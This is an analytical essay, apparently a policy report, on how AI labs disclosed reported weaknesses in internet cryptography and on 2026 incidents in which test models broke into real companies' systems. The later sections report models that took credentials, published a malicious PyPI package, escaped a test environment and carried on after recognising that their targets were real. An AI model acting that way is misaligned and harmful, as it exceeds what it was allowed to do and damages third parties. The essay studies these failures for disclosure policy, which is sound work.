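| They have restricted access and strengthened safeguards | Perhaps some new refusals by their models | Nearly everything else |

The officials' agreement is weaker evidence than independent assessments would be, because they may all be relying on the same analysis. The US agencies consulted the companies when making their assessment, and the NSA briefed the NCSC, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The officials' wording also differs slightly. The US agencies ruled out an "immediate and widespread" threat, which does not exclude an immediate threat to a few targets.

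"Separately" could mean that both companies found the same weakness or that each found a different one. If they found the same one within a few months, others could probably find it too. If they found different ones, the case is less useful as evidence about rediscovery and more useful as evidence about how many weaknesses remain. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, spoke of a single discovery, while the US agencies spoke of several, so the public comments don't show which happened.

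The companies' refusal to give dates also makes "promptly" impossible to judge. The NSA reportedly asked Anthropic to pause its research in October. If it asked because of these findings, the agency knew about them by 31 October at the latest, at least 32 days before its public notice. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and the NSA may have had another reason to ask.

The companies could make some of their claims checkable later without publishing the attack now, for example by publishing a hash of each full report, as Anthropic does in its ledger of software flaws. Once a report was released, its hash would show that the companies had already written it when they published the hash, but not that the mathematics was right.

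### Which systems may be affected

Matishak and Martin report that the government's guidance tells operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use, and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems they can't yet upgrade. From this, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the weakness is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which do many of the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes his reasoning that the attack must also work on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum ones.

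This is a reasonable guess, but the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken the listed methods. The US government had not approved any of them for national security systems, so the NSA may have been repeating its existing rules. One other hint appears in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), which notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was "broken".

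Cryptographers use the word "break" more broadly than most people. Schneier (2026) had already warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can astonish researchers without exposing any real traffic. The best published attack on P-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ operations. The next table shows how long attacks of different strengths would take on a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second. The two lower figures are invented.

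| Operations needed | Time on that machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About ten trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |

A cryptographer could reasonably call P-256 broken in either of the last two rows. In the second-to-last row, a company could take several years to replace the curve, while in the last, a wealthy government might already be reading selected messages. "No immediate threat" suggests something closer to the second-to-last row, but outsiders have no number with which to check this.

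### Who heard before the public

Cloudflare appears to be the only platform provider that has publicly confirmed a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on the day of the notice that the company had been "briefed on something" and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Prince did not say who had briefed Cloudflare, when, or in how much detail.

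It is unknown whether Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also had the details. They presumably saw the joint announcement before signing it, but a company can support a faster migration without knowing which algorithm is weak. There is no public sign that smaller hosting companies, other content-delivery companies, Mozilla or the certificate issuers heard anything early. They may have heard without saying so, since Soghoian understands that those who know are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

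NIST's position is also unclear. Its short statement, posted late on 3 December, named no algorithm and expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks the statement probably referred only to the published lattice research. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods, but a bank choosing what to replace first needs to know which ones are weak.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the longest head start because they found the weaknesses. Their usual disclosure policies cover flaws that a maintainer or vendor can fix, so those policies don't help much here. Neither company has given a date for naming the affected systems.

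### What migration asks of cloud companies, browsers and certificate issuers

A secure web connection uses public-key cryptography for two purposes. The browser and server first agree on a secret key, which protects the contents of the connection. The server also proves its identity with a digital signature and a certificate, a file in which a trusted issuer vouches for the site.

Companies have made more progress on the first job. Major browsers and large content-delivery companies already support ML-KEM, but many websites' own servers do not. Software usually pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If the curve is now weak, the pair's security depends mostly on ML-KEM. This is a good reason to have installed ML-KEM, but it also makes the long-term doubts about lattices more important.

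Cloud and content-delivery companies still have to deal with less visible connections, such as the one between Cloudflare and a website's own server, which may not use ML-KEM even when the visitor's connection to Cloudflare does. Cloud companies also have to check traffic between data centres, remote-access systems, stored keys and backups. The NSA advises moving web connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects them, because older versions don't support ML-KEM. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, advises customers to find out what their cloud provider plans, since many customers can't make these changes themselves.

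Certificates are further behind and harder to change:

1. Certificate issuers create new signing keys, usually in special hardware that has to support ML-DSA, the new signature standard.
2. Browser makers add those keys to the lists of issuers their products trust.
3. Websites obtain and install new certificates, usually keeping the old ones for older devices.
4. Browsers stop accepting the old kind.

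Users don't get the full benefit until the last step, when browsers stop accepting certificates with the old type of signature. Until then, an attacker who can forge those signatures can present a fake certificate even for a site that has already switched. Browser makers therefore have to decide when to cut off every site and device that hasn't switched. A software patch is much easier in this respect, since the first server to install it is immediately safer.

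The new signatures are also much larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. A typical web connection carries about five signatures and two public keys, which total 448 bytes with P-256 and 14,724 with ML-DSA. The extra data slows connections and can cause problems with old network equipment. Engineers are working on more compact certificates, but an urgent deadline might force companies to adopt the larger version first.

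Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, a copy of the NSA notice, warns that the signature checks in firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A server's chip may contain a permanent key that it uses to check new firmware. If attackers could forge signatures for that key, the owner might have to replace the hardware. TianoCore's flaw needs only new firmware, though the update may take a year to reach servers.

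### The labs' target of mid-2027

OpenAI and Anthropic say they will complete their own migration in the first half of 2027, at most 207 days after the joint statement, instead of "several years out". They plan to migrate critical systems earlier. Google had set a target of 2029. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order from June requires US agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and the rest by 2035. Otto, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. New purchases for national security systems must meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements from 1 January 2027.

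The labs' migration target may be the best public evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses, because they know the details and have chosen to do expensive work quickly. But foreign governments have an obvious interest in stealing their models and unpublished findings, which gives the labs a reason to hurry that not everyone shares. They also have fewer old devices to support than a bank or a phone network. The labs can't complete the certificate steps alone, so they may count a system as migrated while browsers still accept its old certificate.

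Most organisations probably shouldn't copy the schedule. Horne recommends a measured approach for most users, and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, calls the move a strategic priority, not an emergency. Soghoian worries about a rushed version of the year 2000 preparations, in which the upgrade itself could cause outages. The sensible first step is the inventory the NSA recommends, because it's useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak and can't take a service offline.

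### How long secrecy can last

The companies say they are withholding their methods until defenders have had time to act. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for the lattice papers, because people already use the affected systems and an attacker might be able to exploit the weakness. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Publishing a working method before anyone has replaced the old cryptography would be reckless.

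But the weakness has to stay secret until the migration is finished. The rediscovery model used earlier for Quillzip roughly estimates the chance that no outsider will have found the weakness by a given date, counting from 5 December 2026. The first row uses RAND's 2017 estimate for software flaws, which may not apply to mathematics, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Mean time until an outsider finds it | 30 June 2027, the labs' target | End of 2029, Google's target | End of 2030, the first federal deadline |
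|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 years | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| 5 years | 89% | 54% | 44% |
| 180 days | 32% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Secrecy protects the labs themselves fairly well unless rediscovery is fast, but it is much less likely to protect a government agency that finishes in 2030. The companies' own argument supports this, since they stress that "American labs are not the only research labs". The facts they have withheld include the time between their two discoveries, which would help outsiders estimate which row is closest.

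A middle course is to name the affected algorithms and keep the attack secret. The cohttp case shows that a small hint can be enough for an attacker with a good model. But Valsorda, Prince and Schneier have already given the public several hints, so a capable attacker knows where to start. Silence now mainly affects administrators who won't replace working equipment based only on a rumour. Naming the algorithms could cause some panic, though that has already started. Tsai cites a report that four bitcoin wallets, unused since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin within hours of the government's warning.

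### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports responsible disclosure when people need time to protect systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and no government can keep mathematics within its borders. If legitimate researchers stop, they may leave the next discovery to someone who won't report it.

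Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest. HAWK, which its designers withdrew before anyone had deployed it, illustrates her argument well.

The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument that slowing research won't stop adversaries, but it doesn't mention that both companies had reportedly stopped some of that research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Reuters added that Google had almost halted its cryptography research in November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed such accounts.

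A short pause would be easy to defend because it would give the companies time to secure the findings and decide who should work on them. There is little point in finding more weaknesses while nobody has dealt with the first. A long pause would be a mistake because the world is about to depend on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the best time to find a flaw in them is before the migration is complete.

The NSA is also considering lasting controls, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), another summary of Reuters' reporting. People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Many academic cryptographers are not US citizens and could have trouble getting a clearance. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down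 AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

### Could a government exploit what it learns?

An agency that hears of a weakness early can protect its own country's systems, but it can also use it to read other people's messages. This worry is greater for cryptography than for ordinary software. Breaking into a server may leave traces, but decrypting recorded traffic on one's own computers leaves none, so outsiders would probably never find out.

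The NSA's history makes the worry reasonable. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) recounts the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. In 2007 two researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret relationship between its constants could predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography, and NIST withdrew the method from its draft guidance the following year. Some people also suspect that the NSA sabotaged the curves it supplied in the 1990s, which include P-256. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported reconstructing the starting values behind NIST's curves using an ordinary random-number generator and timestamps, which makes sabotage less likely.

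Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found the new weaknesses and kept them for itself. Only people with access to classified information can say. The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the flaws it discovers. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

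The public warning is some evidence that the NSA did not mainly want to exploit the weakness, since the agency told potential targets to change their encryption. But the NSA also has to protect American systems, and it couldn't expect two private companies to stay silent forever, so it had other reasons to give the warning. It could also urge everyone to change their encryption while reading the traffic of those who are slow to do so.

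The companies could reduce the risk while still telling the government. They could give the same report to NIST and a few outside cryptographers on the same day, so that the NSA would not be the only judge of how serious the weakness was. They could also set a date for naming the affected algorithms and let no single agency postpone it. Foreign users would still be at a disadvantage. The NSA told the UK, but it is unknown whether any other government had a briefing before 2 December.

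### What Chinese and EU law require

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said that any law required them to report. Chinese and European Union laws do require reporting, but mainly from companies that sell products.

| | China's vulnerability rules (2021) | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Suppliers of network products | Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU |
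| What triggers the duty | Learning of a vulnerability in the product | Learning that attackers are actively exploiting one |
| First deadline | 2 days | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Limits on sharing | Nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier | Response teams normally share reports with one another but may delay this for security reasons |
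| In force | Since September 2021 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |

The EU has the shorter reporting deadline, but China's duty to report starts much earlier. Suppose a manufacturer that sells its routers in both places learns of the Quillzip flaw on day 10, and attackers begin using it on day 60. The Chinese rules would require a report by day 12. If the manufacturer noticed the attacks on the day they began, the EU Act would require a first warning by day 61 and a fuller report by day 63. The Chinese government would know of the flaw for 45 days before the Quillzip maintainers released their fix on day 57.

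If an embargo includes a company subject to the Chinese rules, the finder can expect the Chinese government to learn of the flaw within days. Leaving the company out would limit how many people know about the flaw but expose the company's customers for longer. The rules encourage but don't require independent finders to report to the ministry, and they restrict publication before a fix exists. People outside China can still publish flaws in Chinese products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found no sign that China had tightened disclosure after Project Glasswing began, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws.

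The EU's approach carries less risk of a government hoarding unknown flaws, because attackers already know about a flaw by the time the government hears of it. But the reports may describe flaws that have no fix, and a break-in at ENISA or a national team could reveal many of them at once. The option to delay sharing is meant to limit this risk.

Neither law fits a weakness in mathematics well. Nobody has reported attacks using the December discoveries, so the EU duty would not yet apply. The Chinese rules cover flaws in products, and it is unclear whether a weakness in an algorithm that thousands of products use would count. If it did, every supplier that was told the details would have two days to report the same weakness to the ministry. The NSA reportedly wants a first look at findings, which would move US practice closer to China's because the government would learn of a weakness before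 most of the people who have to repair it. As reported, the proposal sets no deadline for the agency to tell them.

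## Test models that broke into outside systems

OpenAI and Anthropic had harmed nobody when they reported the weaknesses in internet encryption, but earlier in 2026 both had to report security problems that their own models had already used to break into outside systems. Models from four developers entered real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that measures how well unreleased models can attack computers. The models were supposed to attack simulated companies, but the test environment was misconfigured and had live internet access.

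According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the name of one invented target matched a real domain, and a few models attacked the real site. The models mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and exposed credentials. In the most serious case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

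### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models enter real companies' systems during Irregular's tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate intrusion by its models at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. |
| 23 to 24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three break-ins. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations. |
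| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI. |
| Late July | Irregular tells Google and Meta. |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its announcement. |
| 4 August | OpenAI makes its announcement. |
| 5 August | Meta makes its announcement. |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. |

Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers. Anthropic says it found the break-ins itself and told Irregular, which is compatible with Irregular's statement that it notified the "relevant labs" in late July. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face helped uncover several other incidents, because it prompted Anthropic to start looking, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

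Google disclosed its incidents last, 50 days after Anthropic and after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google says its model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and did no damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think it had to disclose the incidents publicly. That view has some merit, since publicity can embarrass a company without making it safer, but Anthropic had already shown that a developer could describe such break-ins without naming the companies.

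Irregular says it waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented, but later in the same post it mentions only "some of the relevant parties". The second version is more accurate. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), published the day after Google's confirmation, describes Irregular's account as an earlier report.

### What the affected companies heard

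The four developers' announcements describe eight affected companies, but some of these are probably the same company. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the domain with the matching name. If all four developers counted that domain's owner, the total is five companies.

| Developer | Companies entered | Who told them | When | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Anthropic | Notices sent on 27 July, two companies reached by 30 July | Anthropic was working with those two |
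| OpenAI | 1 | Unclear | By 4 August | Unclear |
| Meta | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | 3 | Google, perhaps with Irregular | By 18 September | Unclear |

OpenAI (2026) says only that affected third parties "were notified", but not by whom. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's security team contacted the three companies. Heather Adkins, who leads that team, said Google "ensured the three entities were made aware", which could also mean that Irregular told them. Irregular uses similar wording about all the affected parties and gives no dates. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta was still investigating when it made its announcement, but doesn't say when the affected company found out.

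It is also uncertain whether anyone fixed the weaknesses. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, but he was talking about the isolation of Irregular's own tests. That correction stops test models from reaching the site, but other attackers can still guess a weak password. Irregular says the site with the matching name lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it, so its owner needed to hear about the weaknesses as well as the break-in.

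Other people may also have needed to be notified. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic notified PyPI and counts the security company among its three affected organisations, but it doesn't say in its account whether it looked for the owners of the other 14 systems, some of which were probably also automated scanners.

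Most of the known delay in notification arose because nobody had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying them, with a weekend in between, but at least 88 days after the earliest break-ins in April. The two companies it reached hadn't detected anything themselves. Only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed involved entry into outside systems. Irregular says such behaviour usually began hundreds of steps into a test, when the logs were already full of legitimate attacks on simulated targets. Better monitoring could have alerted these companies months earlier, compared with at most three days for a stricter notification rule.

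### How a breach notice differs from a vulnerability report

A company whose systems a model has entered needs different information from a vendor whose product has a flaw.

| | Vulnerability report | Breach notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How someone could get in | Who got in and what they did |
| Useful contents | Affected product, proof of the flaw, perhaps a patch | Times, accounts and data reached, changes made, logs |
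| Timing | After the finder has confirmed the flaw | Immediately, even if some details are missing |
| Secrecy | Usually private until a fix is ready | The recipient may have to tell customers, regulators or police |
| Sender's position | Has normally done the recipient no harm | Caused the breach and may be liable for it |

Calling a breach a vulnerability can cause practical problems. Under EU data-protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that is told only about a vulnerability might not check whether it has to report a breach.

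A company that never noticed the intrusion depends heavily on the developer's records to learn what happened. The developer also has an interest in making the intrusion sound minor, which affects how far the company can trust its account. An outside review can help. Anthropic was discussing one in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts.

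OpenAI combined the two kinds of message in a separate case. In June its agents entered several Australian government websites, and one of them reached a Medicare database. Futurism's *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (2026) quotes the email OpenAI sent about three months later. OpenAI first notified the recipient of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity". It then explained that the model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

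The email contains much of what a breach notice should, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the first sentence should have said that OpenAI's model had entered the server in June. Security teams now receive so many AI-generated vulnerability reports that the recipients could easily have put this email in the queue with the rest.

### Why neither disclosure policy fits

OpenAI's disclosure policy is limited to code review and to flaws its staff happen to notice, so it doesn't cover a test model attacking a live website. Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only with authorisation, which none of the affected companies had given. Those companies may well have been running open-source software, which the policy covers. But a weak password is one company's setup mistake, so the software's maintainers have nothing to fix.

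A disclosure window wouldn't achieve much here either, because the owner of a badly protected website can change the password the same day, and nobody else has to install anything.

Some of the usual checks, such as OpenAI's practice of having a security engineer review each AI-found flaw, would delay a breach notice. After a break-in, the record of what the model did is already good evidence that the weakness was real, so the developer should tell the affected company immediately and send the full analysis later.

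Sometimes a developer has to send both a vulnerability report and a breach notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models first used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, so OpenAI had to report the flaw to the software's maker as well as notify Hugging Face of the breach.

A policy written for authorised research can reasonably leave out break-ins, since including them might seem to excuse them. But developers then need a separate commitment to notify companies whose systems a model has entered, with a time limit. OpenAI said in August that it would set up clearer processes for notification. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had told dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models. It was working through cases on a rolling basis, starting with those in which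 a model might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a third party's site. That order is sensible, but it gives companies further down the list no date by which they will be told.

### One supplier's fault, or four developers without a shared plan

Irregular says all the announcements concern the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Constantin largely accepts this and sees a failure of supplier management rather than four laboratories separately losing control of their models. The evidence mostly supports that reading. Irregular ran all the tests, the same matching name appears in several accounts, and Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they had no internet access.

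But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. Irregular's mistake explains how the models got out, but not why some continued despite signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on, while Gemini and an Anthropic research model stopped.

The developers were also partly responsible for the test setup. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests better.

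The other reading is that four developers shared a problem but had no common way to handle it. Their separate announcements made one supplier's fault look like a series of unrelated escapes. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's as the third such case in recent weeks. Google's part did not become public until September.

The developers did have a common contact in Irregular, which worked for all four and had passed the news on by the end of July. But there seems to have been no agreement on what to do next, including who would tell the affected companies and when each developer would go public. Irregular deferred to its customers' separate schedules. It would have found it hard to do otherwise, because the developers were paying it and the fault was partly its own.

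The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) handled a separate set of incidents somewhat differently. In its July tests, models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the permitted targets. AISI had published its own account by the time OpenAI announced the incidents, so readers could see from the start that the incidents were related. AISI was slower to notify OpenAI privately, telling it on 3 August about activity AISI had identified on 28 July.

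Those tests also showed why developers may need to know about each other's incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that the other laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. Until someone cancels such a token, other people's models or attackers can use it.

### What a joint notice would have changed

A joint private notice could have helped companies much more than a joint public announcement in early August, which would have done little for those that had already heard privately. It could have particularly helped the owner of the domain with the matching name, because as many as four developers' models may have entered that company's systems. Claude took credentials and data, an OpenAI model found and used credentials, and Meta's model reportedly altered the internal environment of the company it entered.

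If the owner changed its passwords and checked its files after hearing from Anthropic on 27 July, it could have missed a change made by Meta's model, or had to restart its investigation when another developer got in touch. One combined notice would have listed every known break-in, stolen credential and altered file, and named one person to call with questions.

Irregular was in the best position to prepare that notice because it had run all the tests. It would still have needed some of the developers' transcripts, and it has since recommended that companies agree in advance on how to share such evidence. Sharing contacts could also have helped. If another developer's model had entered the systems of the company that Anthropic couldn't reach, that developer might have found someone there who would answer.

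Waiting for all the developers to agree would have delayed notice to the three companies in Anthropic's case by at least two days, because OpenAI didn't hear from Irregular until 29 July. The developer that discovers a break-in should therefore tell the affected company immediately, and the combined notice can follow. That company may also not want four AI developers to know how weak its security is, so Irregular could have gathered the records and sent the full account only to that company.

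Developers could put these duties in their contracts with testing companies, specifying who contacts an affected company, within how many hours, and which records they must provide. The contracts could also set a date after which any party may publish an anonymous account, so that one developer can't delay the others. OpenAI and Anthropic published identical text about the cryptographic weaknesses in December, so competitors can evidently coordinate when they want to. But they had time to agree on the wording because the public faced no immediate threat, whereas a company with an intruder in its database needs to be told the same day.
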